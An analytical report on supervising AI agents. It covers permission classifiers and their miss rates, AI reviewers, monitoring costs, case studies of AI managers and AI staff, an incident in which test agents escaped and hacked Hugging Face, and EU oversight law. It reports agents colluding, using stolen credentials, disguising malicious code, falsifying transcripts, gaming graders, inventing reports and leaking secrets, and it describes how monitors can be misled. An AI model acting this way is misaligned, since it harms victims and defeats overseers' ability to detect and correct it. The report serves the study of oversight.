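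The result therefore shows that auto mode does better than people who click through a stream of requests, but not that it does better than someone who carefully reviews a few important actions. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did better than these testers, even though a silent defect is presumably much harder to spot than a dangerous command. Claude Code users also seem to pay more attention to some decisions than to others. They reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. They may reject some plans because they prefer a different approach rather than because the plan is wrong, but the rejections suggest that people still exercise judgement when deciding on the whole job.

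Even then, the agent can influence the decision. *Handoff* cites a trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have chosen it anyway.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, against 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment. An AI model graded the harm, and users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also leave out sessions that weren't flagged. If auto mode sessions were three times as likely to be flagged, for example, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode overall.

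Many users were already skipping some or all manual approvals. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62 per cent of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. Auto mode adds supervision for these users where there was little or none.

### What the AI approvers miss

Anthropic measured both of auto mode's error rates in earlier tests. The classifier first runs a quick filter that allows or blocks each action and leans towards blocking. If the filter blocks an action, the classifier considers the same information again and reasons about it before deciding.

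| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95 per cent of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. The 17 per cent miss rate is an estimate from only 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted, so the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic says the classifier is not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

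In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a proposed change, and Claude might overwrite the project's history. The hotel company's supervisor could make the same mistake if the finance manager wrote "please sort out this supplier's account" and the payment agent took that as permission to change the bank details.

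The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read. This prevents the agent from justifying its actions to the classifier, and a note hidden in an invoice can't reach the classifier directly. It also addresses one of Carlucci and colleagues' concerns, that a reviewer's judgement will follow the agent's account. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and documents, the classifier got worse at detecting overreaching actions. Without them, though, it sometimes can't distinguish details the agent looked up from details the agent made up.

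When an action is blocked, the agent is told why and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system brings in the user, or ends the session if no user is available. A monitor that blocks only one action at a time needs this kind of stopping rule.

Apollo Research, an outside tester, found further weaknesses by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the results to improve the classifier. Its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent, including on some that Anthropic had never seen. In another evaluation, which Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack its models with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded with no permission checks, so the result was mostly due to the models' own resistance to such attacks.

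OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, has a similar feature, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe. Codex works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area in which it can edit certain files and run commands but can't, for example, reach the internet freely. A separate agent reviews any request to go outside it. In an example based on OpenAI's internal use, 10,000 actions go as follows:

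1. Codex carries out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, without review.
2. The AI reviewer looks at the other 720 and approves 713.
3. It refuses seven. In four of those cases Codex finds a safer way to continue, and in three it stops and asks the user.

With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720 requests, so the AI reviewer cuts interruptions by a factor of more than 200. On artificial test cases, it refused 90.3 per cent of overreaching actions. Across three kinds of action prompted by hidden instructions, it refused 99.3 per cent.

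OpenAI's figure for harmless actions is harder to interpret, because Trębacz and colleagues measured it on requests that users had approved. The reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of these, but if users approve almost everything, some of its refusals may have been correct. They also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and warn that it offers little protection against an agent that hides its intentions. Such an agent could make a harmful request look ordinary, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where OpenAI doesn't use the reviewer for routine actions.

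Neither company has run its approver on the other's test cases, so the figures of 89 and 90.3 per cent don't show which is better. Both companies also use their own models as supervisors, so worker and supervisor may well share blind spots that the company's own tests would miss.

### Code review when the volume doubles

Reviewing finished code takes longer than approving a command, which takes seconds. Developers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before merging it into the shared code. Agents increase the number of these requests. Anthropic says that users at business customers that adopted auto mode submit about 25 per cent more of them, though keen adopters may have been more productive to begin with.

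He and colleagues (July 2026) studied 802 developers whose number of pull requests doubled. The share merged and the share later reversed both stayed flat. One reading is that reviewers kept up with the increase. If agents had submitted a lot of bad code, reviewers should have rejected a larger share of pull requests, or the firm should have reversed a larger share later.

Alternatively, reviewers may have approved much of the work without checking it closely. The merge rate would also stay flat if reviewers accepted nearly everything, whatever its quality. The reversal rate is better evidence because it depends on what happens after approval, but it counts only faults that someone noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change. And if the reversal rate stays flat while the number of changes doubles, the number of reversals doubles too.

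Flat rates therefore aren't enough to show whether people are still supervising the work. It would help to measure how long reviewers spend on each change and how many planted defects they find. A firm should also allow for the size of the changes, since 200 small ones may take no longer to review than 100 large ones.

Some firms add an AI reviewer to reduce the load. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that an AI model reviews every internal pull request at OpenAI and that more than 80 per cent of developers' reactions are positive. Those reactions suggest that its comments are useful, but developers can't react to a fault that it didn't mention. The reviewer does better when it can read the whole project rather than just the changed lines. It is also part of the same Codex model that writes the code, so it may miss the same faults that the model missed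 when writing.

### Why one person can assist many robotaxis

People often use remote assistance for robotaxis as a model of how one person can supervise many machines. The cars drive themselves, and the human assistant doesn't watch every journey. When a car's software can't interpret something, such as an unusual roadworks layout, it sends the assistant a request for advice.

Suppose each car sends one request for help an hour and each answer takes a minute. An assistant busy all the time could serve 60 cars, but the queue would become very long. An assistant busy half the time could serve 30 and would usually answer quickly. The span of control therefore depends mainly on how often the machines send requests and how long each answer takes.

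One remote assistant can support many self-driving cars because the questions are short, the answer is often visible on camera, and a car can usually slow down or stop while it waits. A held payment can wait too. But a car requests help only when it detects a problem. An agent that pays a convincing forgery or writes code with a hidden defect hasn't detected one, so it won't request help. One person can safely supervise many agents only if something else catches those errors.

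### What AI monitoring costs

AI supervisors cost less than people, but each action they check uses computing power. Running the best monitor on everything is very expensive, so developers often use cheap monitors widely and save the stronger ones for riskier work, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains.

*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the extra computing cost of one set of safety classifiers from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent by running a light check on everything and a more expensive one on whatever looked suspicious. If the hotel company spent $10,000 a month on running its agents, that would reduce the cost of monitoring from $2,300 to about $100. But these classifiers look for forbidden content in a model's output, and a supervisor that had to compare each invoice with orders and past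 payments might cost more. Anthropic says the classifier in auto mode adds a small number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) for each action, and it has stopped charging many of its customers for them.

The larger cost may be paying people to review alerts. The hotel company's 100 agents produce about 200,000 outputs a week. If nearly all are harmless and its supervisor has the 8.5 per cent false-alarm rate of auto mode's quick filter, people would have to review about 17,000 false alarms a week. At three minutes each, that is roughly 850 hours, or the work of 21 people. At the full classifier's 0.4 per cent rate, it is about 40 hours, or one person. A second check could therefore save many times what its extra computing costs, although in auto mode it also raised the miss rate.

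Security teams get more alerts than they can handle. Srikumar and Nguyen say that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss important ones. They also say that 71 per cent of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. Alerts about AI agents could be harder to handle, since deciding whether an agent wrongly rejected a bank customer, for example, takes knowledge of lending as well as security.

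Logging costs money too. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that a bank couldn't practically keep and process a record of every reasoning step and tool use, and that several companies may hold different parts of the record. They suggest recording less detail and monitoring high-stakes agents most closely. But an auditor can't examine steps that nobody recorded, and a firm may not know in advance which details it will need. Restricting what agents can do also reduces the cost, as in OpenAI's example, where 93 per cent of actions stayed inside the sandbox. Restrictions work for harms a firm can anticipate, but monitoring is also meant to catch unanticipated ones.

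These costs may rise as agents become more capable. Google DeepMind published a roadmap in June 2026 for monitoring its internal agents, and expects to need "increasingly costly measures to contain and oversee them".

Human supervision makes AI workers spend time waiting. *Handoff* says Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. Approvals account for only part of that, because some of it is time when the user has gone home or is deciding what to do next.

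## Three cases of supervision in practice

Error rates from coding tools show how often a supervisor stops a bad action, but little about how supervisors and workers affect each other over weeks of work. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 show more of this interaction. Anthropic put an AI manager in charge of an AI shopkeeper, a journalist ran a company staffed by AI agents, and researchers used AI agents to investigate an attack by other AI agents.

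### An AI manager over an AI shopkeeper

In 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let a version of Claude, named Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius found products, set prices and dealt with customers, most of whom worked at Anthropic. It lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling things, notably tungsten cubes, well below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claudius got a newer model, better tools and an AI manager called Seymour Cash.

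Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report to it in a chat channel. In one message, Cash said that it had to approve every financial decision and that nothing should sell at a margin below 50 per cent. The table shows what happened after Cash started.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Fell by about 80% |
| Items given away | Fell by half |
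| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |
| Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently | Cash refused over 100 and approved about eight times as many |

The fall in discounts has to be weighed against the rise in refunds, because a refund gives up the whole price and a discount only part of it. Suppose a shop sells items for $10 and in a normal month gives 100 discounts of $2 and 10 full refunds, which costs it $300. If discounts fall by 80 per cent and refunds triple, it gives up $40 in discounts and $300 in refunds, so it is $40 worse off. The hotel-software company could also mistake a loss for an improvement if it judged its AI supervisor only by the size of the discounts the supervisor allowed.

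Cash approved about 89 per cent of the requests. This doesn't prove it was too lenient, because some customers presumably deserved their refunds, and Claudius may have stopped asking for things it expected Cash to refuse. But Anthropic concluded that Cash hadn't helped much, and that the shop may have started making money despite Cash's management.

One episode shows the problem more clearly than the totals. An engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions to be delivered in January. Neither Claudius nor Cash, its supervisor, thought to check whether the contract was legal, and Cash praised the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds. Cash cancelled the plan at once when another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

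Anthropic thinks Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius because both ran on the same underlying model. The two agents also distracted each other. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the agents had spent the night exchanging ecstatic messages about "eternal transcendence". Stricter instructions eventually stopped this. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful than Cash, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because it had a clearly separate job.

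One of the most helpful changes was a fixed procedure that required Claudius to research the price and delivery time of a new product before answering a customer's request. Previously, it had immediately quoted a low price and an optimistic date. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became more realistic. Tirole predicted that organisations would rely on impersonal rules when supervisors side with workers, and Anthropic did much the same after its AI manager proved too accommodating.

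People still controlled the money, because Claudius had no access to a payment system and had to check with a person before buying anything. Anthropic had kept this rule from the first phase, so the rule can't explain why the shop improved, but it limited what a bad decision could cost. People also stepped in when Claudius offered an employee a security job at less than the minimum wage, and when it announced that another employee had been elected chief executive, based on a colleague's unsupported claim that many people had voted for him.

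The case shows that an AI manager with the power to refuse can share its worker's weaknesses. It doesn't show how often this happens or how much of it was due to the shared model. Besides adding a manager, Anthropic changed the model, tools and instructions, and customers gradually tired of asking for deals. Anthropic didn't run the same shop without the manager, Cash, or with a manager from another developer. Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' mistakes came from training them to be helpful, and a manager built on a different model might have had much the same training.

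### One person over an AI staff

In the summer of 2025, Evan Ratliff, a journalist and former start-up founder, created HurumoAI, a company in which he was the only human. Two AI agents, Kyle Law and Megan Flores, were his co-founders, and three more had jobs in areas such as technology and human resources. The agents could send email, chat and make phone calls. Each had a memory document that recorded everything it had said and done. Ratliff told the company's story in his podcast *Shell Game*.

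In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), Ratliff says the agents did build a working app that thousands of people have used, and that he didn't write any of its code. The app browses the web for people who are tempted to procrastinate and emails them a summary. Ratliff thinks programming suits agents because someone can test whether the code works.

Most of the company's other work had no such test. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff says that agents would phone him to describe work they had never done. He estimates that they invented about 10 per cent of what they told him, and he had to work out which parts. Inventions could also persist. Kyle once claimed to have gone to Stanford, the claim went into its memory document, and Kyle repeated it whenever it came across that entry.

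If 10 per cent of reports were false and the agents made 20 a day, Ratliff would have to check all 20 to find the two false ones. If a decision depended on ten reports, the chance that all ten were true would be 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, assuming independent errors.

These interviews show that supervising the agents took up Ratliff's attention with sorting true reports from false ones, correcting the agents' memories and dealing with activity that had got out of hand. He doesn't say in them how many hours this took, so the case can't show how many agents one person can manage.

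The agents also couldn't tell when to stop doing something or when to respond to something. In Masters of Scale's *Can an AI agent be your CEO?*, Ratliff says he first thought he could keep triggering them to work, but their poor judgment made this "a recipe for chaos".

Ratliff once logged into Megan's email from his phone, which triggered a security alert. He recalls being impressed that Megan contacted Kyle about it unprompted. The two agents then phoned each other, decided there had been a security breach and began telling everyone to change their passwords. A person would probably have first asked whether a colleague had just logged in. Megan was right to escalate the alert, but it went to another agent that knew no more than Megan did. At the hotel company, an AI supervisor that passed doubtful payments to a second AI system could turn a harmless change of bank details into a crisis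 in the same way.

A fixed limit again worked better than instructions. In group phone calls, Kyle kept interrupting even after promising to stop. Ratliff's technical adviser, a Stanford student, wrote a program that gave each agent a set number of turns in a meeting and ended the meeting if any agent exceeded it, so the limit didn't depend on Kyle's restraint.

Ratliff also had Megan supervise a human intern, who was hired to run the company's social media and knew that her bosses were AI agents. According to Masters of Scale, Megan accepted the intern's word that work was finished, even when it couldn't find the work. Megan also forgot what it had asked for, so it couldn't check whether the intern had done it. Ratliff says he doesn't know whether the intern was taking advantage of this, since the agents had also told her things that weren't true and failed to send things they had promised.

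Anthropic's explanation for Seymour Cash, that it shared a model with the worker, can't account for Megan's leniency, because the intern was human. Ratliff blames the way developers train chatbots to please people, and Anthropic blames the same kind of training for many of its shopkeeper's mistakes. If they are right, buying the supervisor from a second developer would only partly solve the problem. The owner would also need to instruct the supervisor to ask for evidence that the work exists, and test whether it asks.

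An agent that tries to please people is also easy to deceive. Ratliff found that if someone pretended to have been on holiday with an agent, the agent would often claim to remember the trip, treat the person as a friend and reveal company information it was supposed to keep private. A fraudster could try the same approach on an AI supervisor that accepts messages from suppliers.

HurumoAI makes a better story when its agents fail, and Ratliff admits he half hoped Kyle would embarrass itself in an interview. He also warns, in Clearer Thinking, that small changes to an agent's instructions can greatly change its behaviour, so nobody can judge an experiment like Anthropic's shop without seeing the full instructions. The same is true of his own company, where Kyle became known as an aggressive founder who boasted about early mornings, but Ratliff had told it at the start that it got up at six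 to check the markets.

Ratliff's agents also ran on a system that he described in February 2026 as almost obsolete, though he added that he hadn't seen a fundamental improvement in AI employees, as opposed to AI programmers. A better memory would probably have prevented some of Megan's failures.

Ratliff became more sceptical about leaving agents to run on their own. He now thinks firms should give them to experienced people as tools, instead of adding them to the staff as colleagues. That would put a knowledgeable person close to each piece of work, but it would mean giving up the idea of a company that can run while its founder is busy elsewhere.

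### AI analysts investigating AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had been exchanging messages on a shared board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

METR and Redwood Research sent three researchers to OpenAI to find out what the agents had done and why. The researchers spent six days there over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Most of the transcripts were very long, and many ran to several million tokens.

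A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take around 50 hours to read. If the transcripts had averaged only a million tokens each, reading them all would have taken 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work. Three people working 12 hours a day for six days could have read about four of them.

The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed several layers of subagents. The work used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. If people would have needed 65,000 hours to do the same reading, that is about $6 per hour replaced. METR says a similar investigation of this much data would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI help.

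The analysts' work was often poor. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Together the analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and didn't highlight the most important findings. The researchers tried to spot-check the work, but individual messages and pieces of reasoning were hard to interpret without a lot of context, so they had to take much of the analysis on trust.

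They believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. The AI analysts were therefore worse than the people they replaced, but better than having no one read the transcripts.

One episode shows how far the analysts could adopt the perspective of the agents they reviewed. An agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that wrote this up didn't make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked another AI analyst to review the episode, it suggested that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. It reasoned that the other agents on the board had approved the change and the agent might have thought it had the owner's permission.

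The second analyst had therefore made the conclusion less accurate. A manager who read only the two AI accounts would have seen some disagreement about how serious the behaviour was, but both accounts understated it.

About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model the researchers were using to investigate it, and the rest ran on an internal research model. METR notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had worked with other agents on things it knew people didn't want, and that reading about this might have made it more inclined to collude with them. The researchers found no case of an analyst lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed one.

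Some of the analysts' checks relied less on their own judgement. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. The results suggested that the agents in their dataset had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages. The analysts also had to estimate when each action took place, and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied. The transcripts suggested that Hugging Face had shut the agents out on 13 July, which matched Hugging Face's account.

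These checks support the findings about who sent messages and when. The findings about motives are less certain because they depend more on interpretation. For example, one automated search found that at least 20 per cent of the agents were interested in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria put the share at around half.

The evidence wasn't completely reliable either. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts. All the falsifications the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but the AI search had missed several of them, and more skilful forgeries would have been harder to spot. Gans and Holden's argument for rare audits depends on the evidence surviving, and here some of the agents under investigation had worked hard to change it.

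A different model might have made different mistakes. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports that Hugging Face carried out its own investigation with GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Comparing the two investigations event by event could reveal errors that only one of the models made. Planting a few invented incidents in the transcripts would show what share of incidents the analysts catch.

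The inquiry shows that AI analysts can make it possible to investigate an incident that produced more material than people could read. It can't show how accurate the analysts were, because the researchers know only about the errors they caught. The people in charge were also experts who were looking for problems with their analysts. A firm that asked an AI system what had gone wrong overnight and only read its summary would have much less protection against errors.

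OpenAI also had some control over the inquiry. It set the period, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published account. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of which closely matched ones METR had already proposed for such inquiries. METR took no payment, and the researchers say OpenAI was open with them and gave them much more data when they asked. But the agreed questions didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and the researchers didn't check the company's account of the incident.

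### Would better monitoring have stopped the attack?

OpenAI says that if its current monitoring system had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The system uses AI to read agents' reasoning and actions and look for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to bypass security. Before the incident, OpenAI had used such monitoring mainly for its internal coding agents, so its high coverage of coding traffic was little help with agents that were taking a test.

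The system would probably have found something. The agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, so a monitor that read it would have had plenty to flag. METR found that the agents didn't seem interested in disguising their plans. They were trying to fool the program that would score their work, and apparently didn't expect it to read their reasoning.

But OpenAI makes this claim with hindsight, about a system that it expanded because of the incident. OpenAI doesn't say how many other alerts the system would have raised in the same week. An alert also doesn't stop anything until someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had already received several warnings.

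| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to agents in a hacking test but decided that the test could continue |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff found a serious compromise and took the affected system offline |
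| 7 July | The hacking tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | The agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19–20 July | An internal alert led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to a decision made on 27 June. The monitoring tool detected suspicious activity that day, and staff correctly identified its source. The failure came afterwards, when they decided how to respond. An earlier alert would have helped only if they had made a different decision.

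They may not have had what they needed to make one. OpenAI says that even after the compromise of early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know the message board existed or understand why it mattered that agents were communicating. The team that saw the board in May and the staff on call in June each had a different part of the explanation. An AI supervisor that passes a case to a person can still achieve little if that person doesn't know about the earlier cases that make it serious.

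The delay at OpenAI's end was longer. The dates in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) show that OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the attack, as a possible victim itself, three days before it found out that it was the source. An alert on 10 July would have come about ten days before that discovery and could have been very valuable if it had led someone to stop the tests.

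OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects to the word "could". It argues that nobody should dismiss agents messaging each other or using the internet when they aren't allowed to, and that reasonable monitoring would have caught the incident.

The more important change may be that OpenAI's new rules call for staff to pause an activity after an urgent alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would have had to stop it unless they could show that nothing was wrong. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alert.

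The rule leaves less to the judgement of whoever is on call, but it also means that a false alarm stops the work if staff can't dismiss it within half an hour. If such pauses became frequent, staff would be under pressure to dismiss alerts quickly or make the monitor less sensitive. OpenAI hasn't published a false-alarm rate for the system, so outsiders can't yet judge how strong that pressure will be.

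## What laws and standards require of supervisors

OpenAI chose its own rule for pausing work after an alert. A firm that uses AI agents must also follow laws, some of which affect whether it may use an AI system as a supervisor. European AI law allows this for most everyday business tasks. The firm will probably still be held responsible for harm its agents cause, whether a human or an AI supervises them.

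### Where Article 14 applies

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, covers only *high-risk* systems. These are mainly safety components of regulated products, and systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education. Paying suppliers isn't one of those uses, so Article 14 probably wouldn't cover the hotel-software company's payment agent or the AI system that supervises it. The article probably would cover an agent that ranked the company's job applicants.

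Other cases are harder to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that companies mostly classify their own systems, and cite a study in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40 per cent of 106 uses of AI. It isn't clear, for example, whether an agent that trains staff on the job counts as vocational education.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed it. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as of 27 July 2026, marks no changes to the wording.

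### What Article 14 requires

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that "natural persons" can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Providers are the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name. A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company or software.

Under paragraph 2, the purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The paragraph doesn't cover a firm's own financial losses, so a system could comply and still lose its owner a lot of money.

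Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to take.

Paragraph 4 lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table shows what each ability might involve if an AI supervisor did the routine checking and a person supervised the AI.

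| Ability in paragraph 4 | What the person above an AI supervisor might need |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The supervisor's measured miss rate, and a sample of the work it passed |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A reason to doubt the supervisor's summaries as well as the agent's |
| Interpret the output correctly | The evidence behind each flag or approval |
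| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Power to overrule both the agent and the supervisor |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | A stop control that works even if the supervisor fails |

The clause on automation bias is weak because it requires a provider to enable people to remain aware of the bias, but not to measure or reduce it. Awareness may not help much, since the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed most of the silent defects despite a warning.

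Paragraph 5 is much stricter, but it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

### Whether a person above an AI supervisor is enough

An AI supervisor can't satisfy Article 14 by itself, because the article requires people to oversee the system. It is less clear whether having one person oversee the AI supervisor would be enough, and no court can settle the question until the article applies.

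The wording leaves room for oversight without a review of each decision. Paragraph 4 gives people the power to override the system "in any particular situation" but doesn't require them to examine every situation. Where the legislators wanted people to confirm each result, they wrote that into paragraph 5. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a Polish legal commentary published by In Principle, describes oversight in which people control only how a system works in aggregate. For instance, if an AI system decided pay rises, a person would check that the results stayed within a set level of parity, without reviewing each employee's rise.

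It is difficult for a person to oversee an AI supervisor "effectively" if she sees only what it flags, because she can't detect the anomalies it overlooks. An average can also look fair when the system has treated one employee very badly. A firm would have a stronger case that its oversight works if she also examined a random sample of unflagged decisions, and if someone had tested how often she and the AI supervisor caught planted errors.

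In a chapter summarised by Universiteit Leiden (2026), Leiden legal scholar Melanie Fink judges the effectiveness of oversight by the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. A manager who can stop the system but must read 300 cases in an afternoon has the authority but lacks a suitable working environment.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 14 suits agents at all. An automatic stop control works only if someone has predicted what should trigger it, and an agent may run into situations nobody predicted. Reversing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action. Providers also need detailed information about the underlying model to help users interpret it, and the Act doesn't clearly require the model's developer to supply enough.

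Providers must design for oversight and tell deployers what to do, but Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Act doesn't clearly oblige deployers to carry out those measures. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority. A court might read those duties more broadly than Gardhouse and colleagues do, since oversight that exists only in a manual would defeat the purpose of the article.

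Technical standards may settle some of this. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is a draft European standard on human oversight that was open for comment until 7 October 2026. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it contains requirements and guidance for any sector, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that the related standard on accuracy offers metrics and methods without setting a minimum level of performance. If the oversight standard did the same, a firm could comply without its supervisor having to catch any particular share of errors.

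*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists with experiments on real overseers as ways for inspectors to test compliance. A checklist is cheap and can confirm that a stop button exists, but not that anyone would press it in time. Experiments could test whether someone would, but they cost more and their results might not apply to a different workplace.

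### The Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus considers the agents first and then their supervisor. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew it up with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers and government institutes. It is a statement of research priorities, with a companion report on managing agents, and has no legal force.

The companion report accepts that people can't approve each action once agents carry out long chains of them. It proposes that people make decisions at points chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Between those points, a firm can monitor agents live, review their work in batches or have AI systems help with oversight. The hotel company might approve changes to bank details one by one and review a day's refunds together.

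A firm could choose the points using the four triggers in Singapore's framework for agents, which Bengio and colleagues cite: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits the user has set. The first two depend on the action, so a firm can often write them as fixed rules. Detecting unusual behaviour usually takes an AI monitor, which may miss it.

The report treats stopping an agent separately from approving its work. The stop control should be outside the agent's reasoning, where the agent can't tamper with it. It should also allow milder responses than shutdown, such as slowing the agent or cutting off one of its tools, and the firm should be able to undo what the agent did. The report goes further than Article 14, which requires a stop button "or a similar procedure" but doesn't specify where it must be.

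Bengio and colleagues also support *graduated autonomy*, in which a firm relaxes its approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible for common errors, but for rare ones, as with audits, showing that the agent is reliable takes much longer than most firms would wait. The firm would also have to start over with each new model.

The Consensus and Article 14 are compatible, because the law gives people powers and the companion report suggests when to use them. The Consensus warns that when developers use AI to oversee AI, the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify that oversight, so it is not a general endorsement of AI supervisors. It makes methods for understanding and verifying such oversight a research priority.

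### Who answers when supervision fails

An AI supervisor can't pay compensation, so the law has to hold a person or organisation liable instead. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites two early cases. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The same year, a US court allowed a claim to proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. A firm may therefore be liable for what its AI system says, and the company that supplied the system may be liable too.

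They also argue that a firm can't excuse itself by saying its agent was unpredictable. Courts in common-law countries usually ask whether the firm could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not exactly how it would happen. After so many published incidents, a firm ought to know that agents can exceed their instructions.

Much of the law is unsettled. Blycha and colleagues quote Anthropic's share-offering documents from November 2026, in which Anthropic says it is unclear whether an agent's actions can legally bind the firm that uses it. Anthropic also warns investors that it might face claims even when the customer was supervising the agent. Stopping an agent may not end the firm's obligations. If the hotel company withdraws an agent's authority, and a supplier who hasn't heard about this agrees a deal with the agent in good faith, the company may still be bound.

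Blycha and colleagues report that California is testing in court whether a developer is responsible for monitoring. They write that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over incidents including the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. They list the complaint as read a month before that date, so one of the dates must be wrong. A ruling on the allegations could be years away.

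Even if the company is legally liable, the blame inside it may fall on whoever was nearest to the failure. Passi and Singh warn of this "moral crumple zone", a term from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The person blamed protects the reputation of the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact to protect the people inside.

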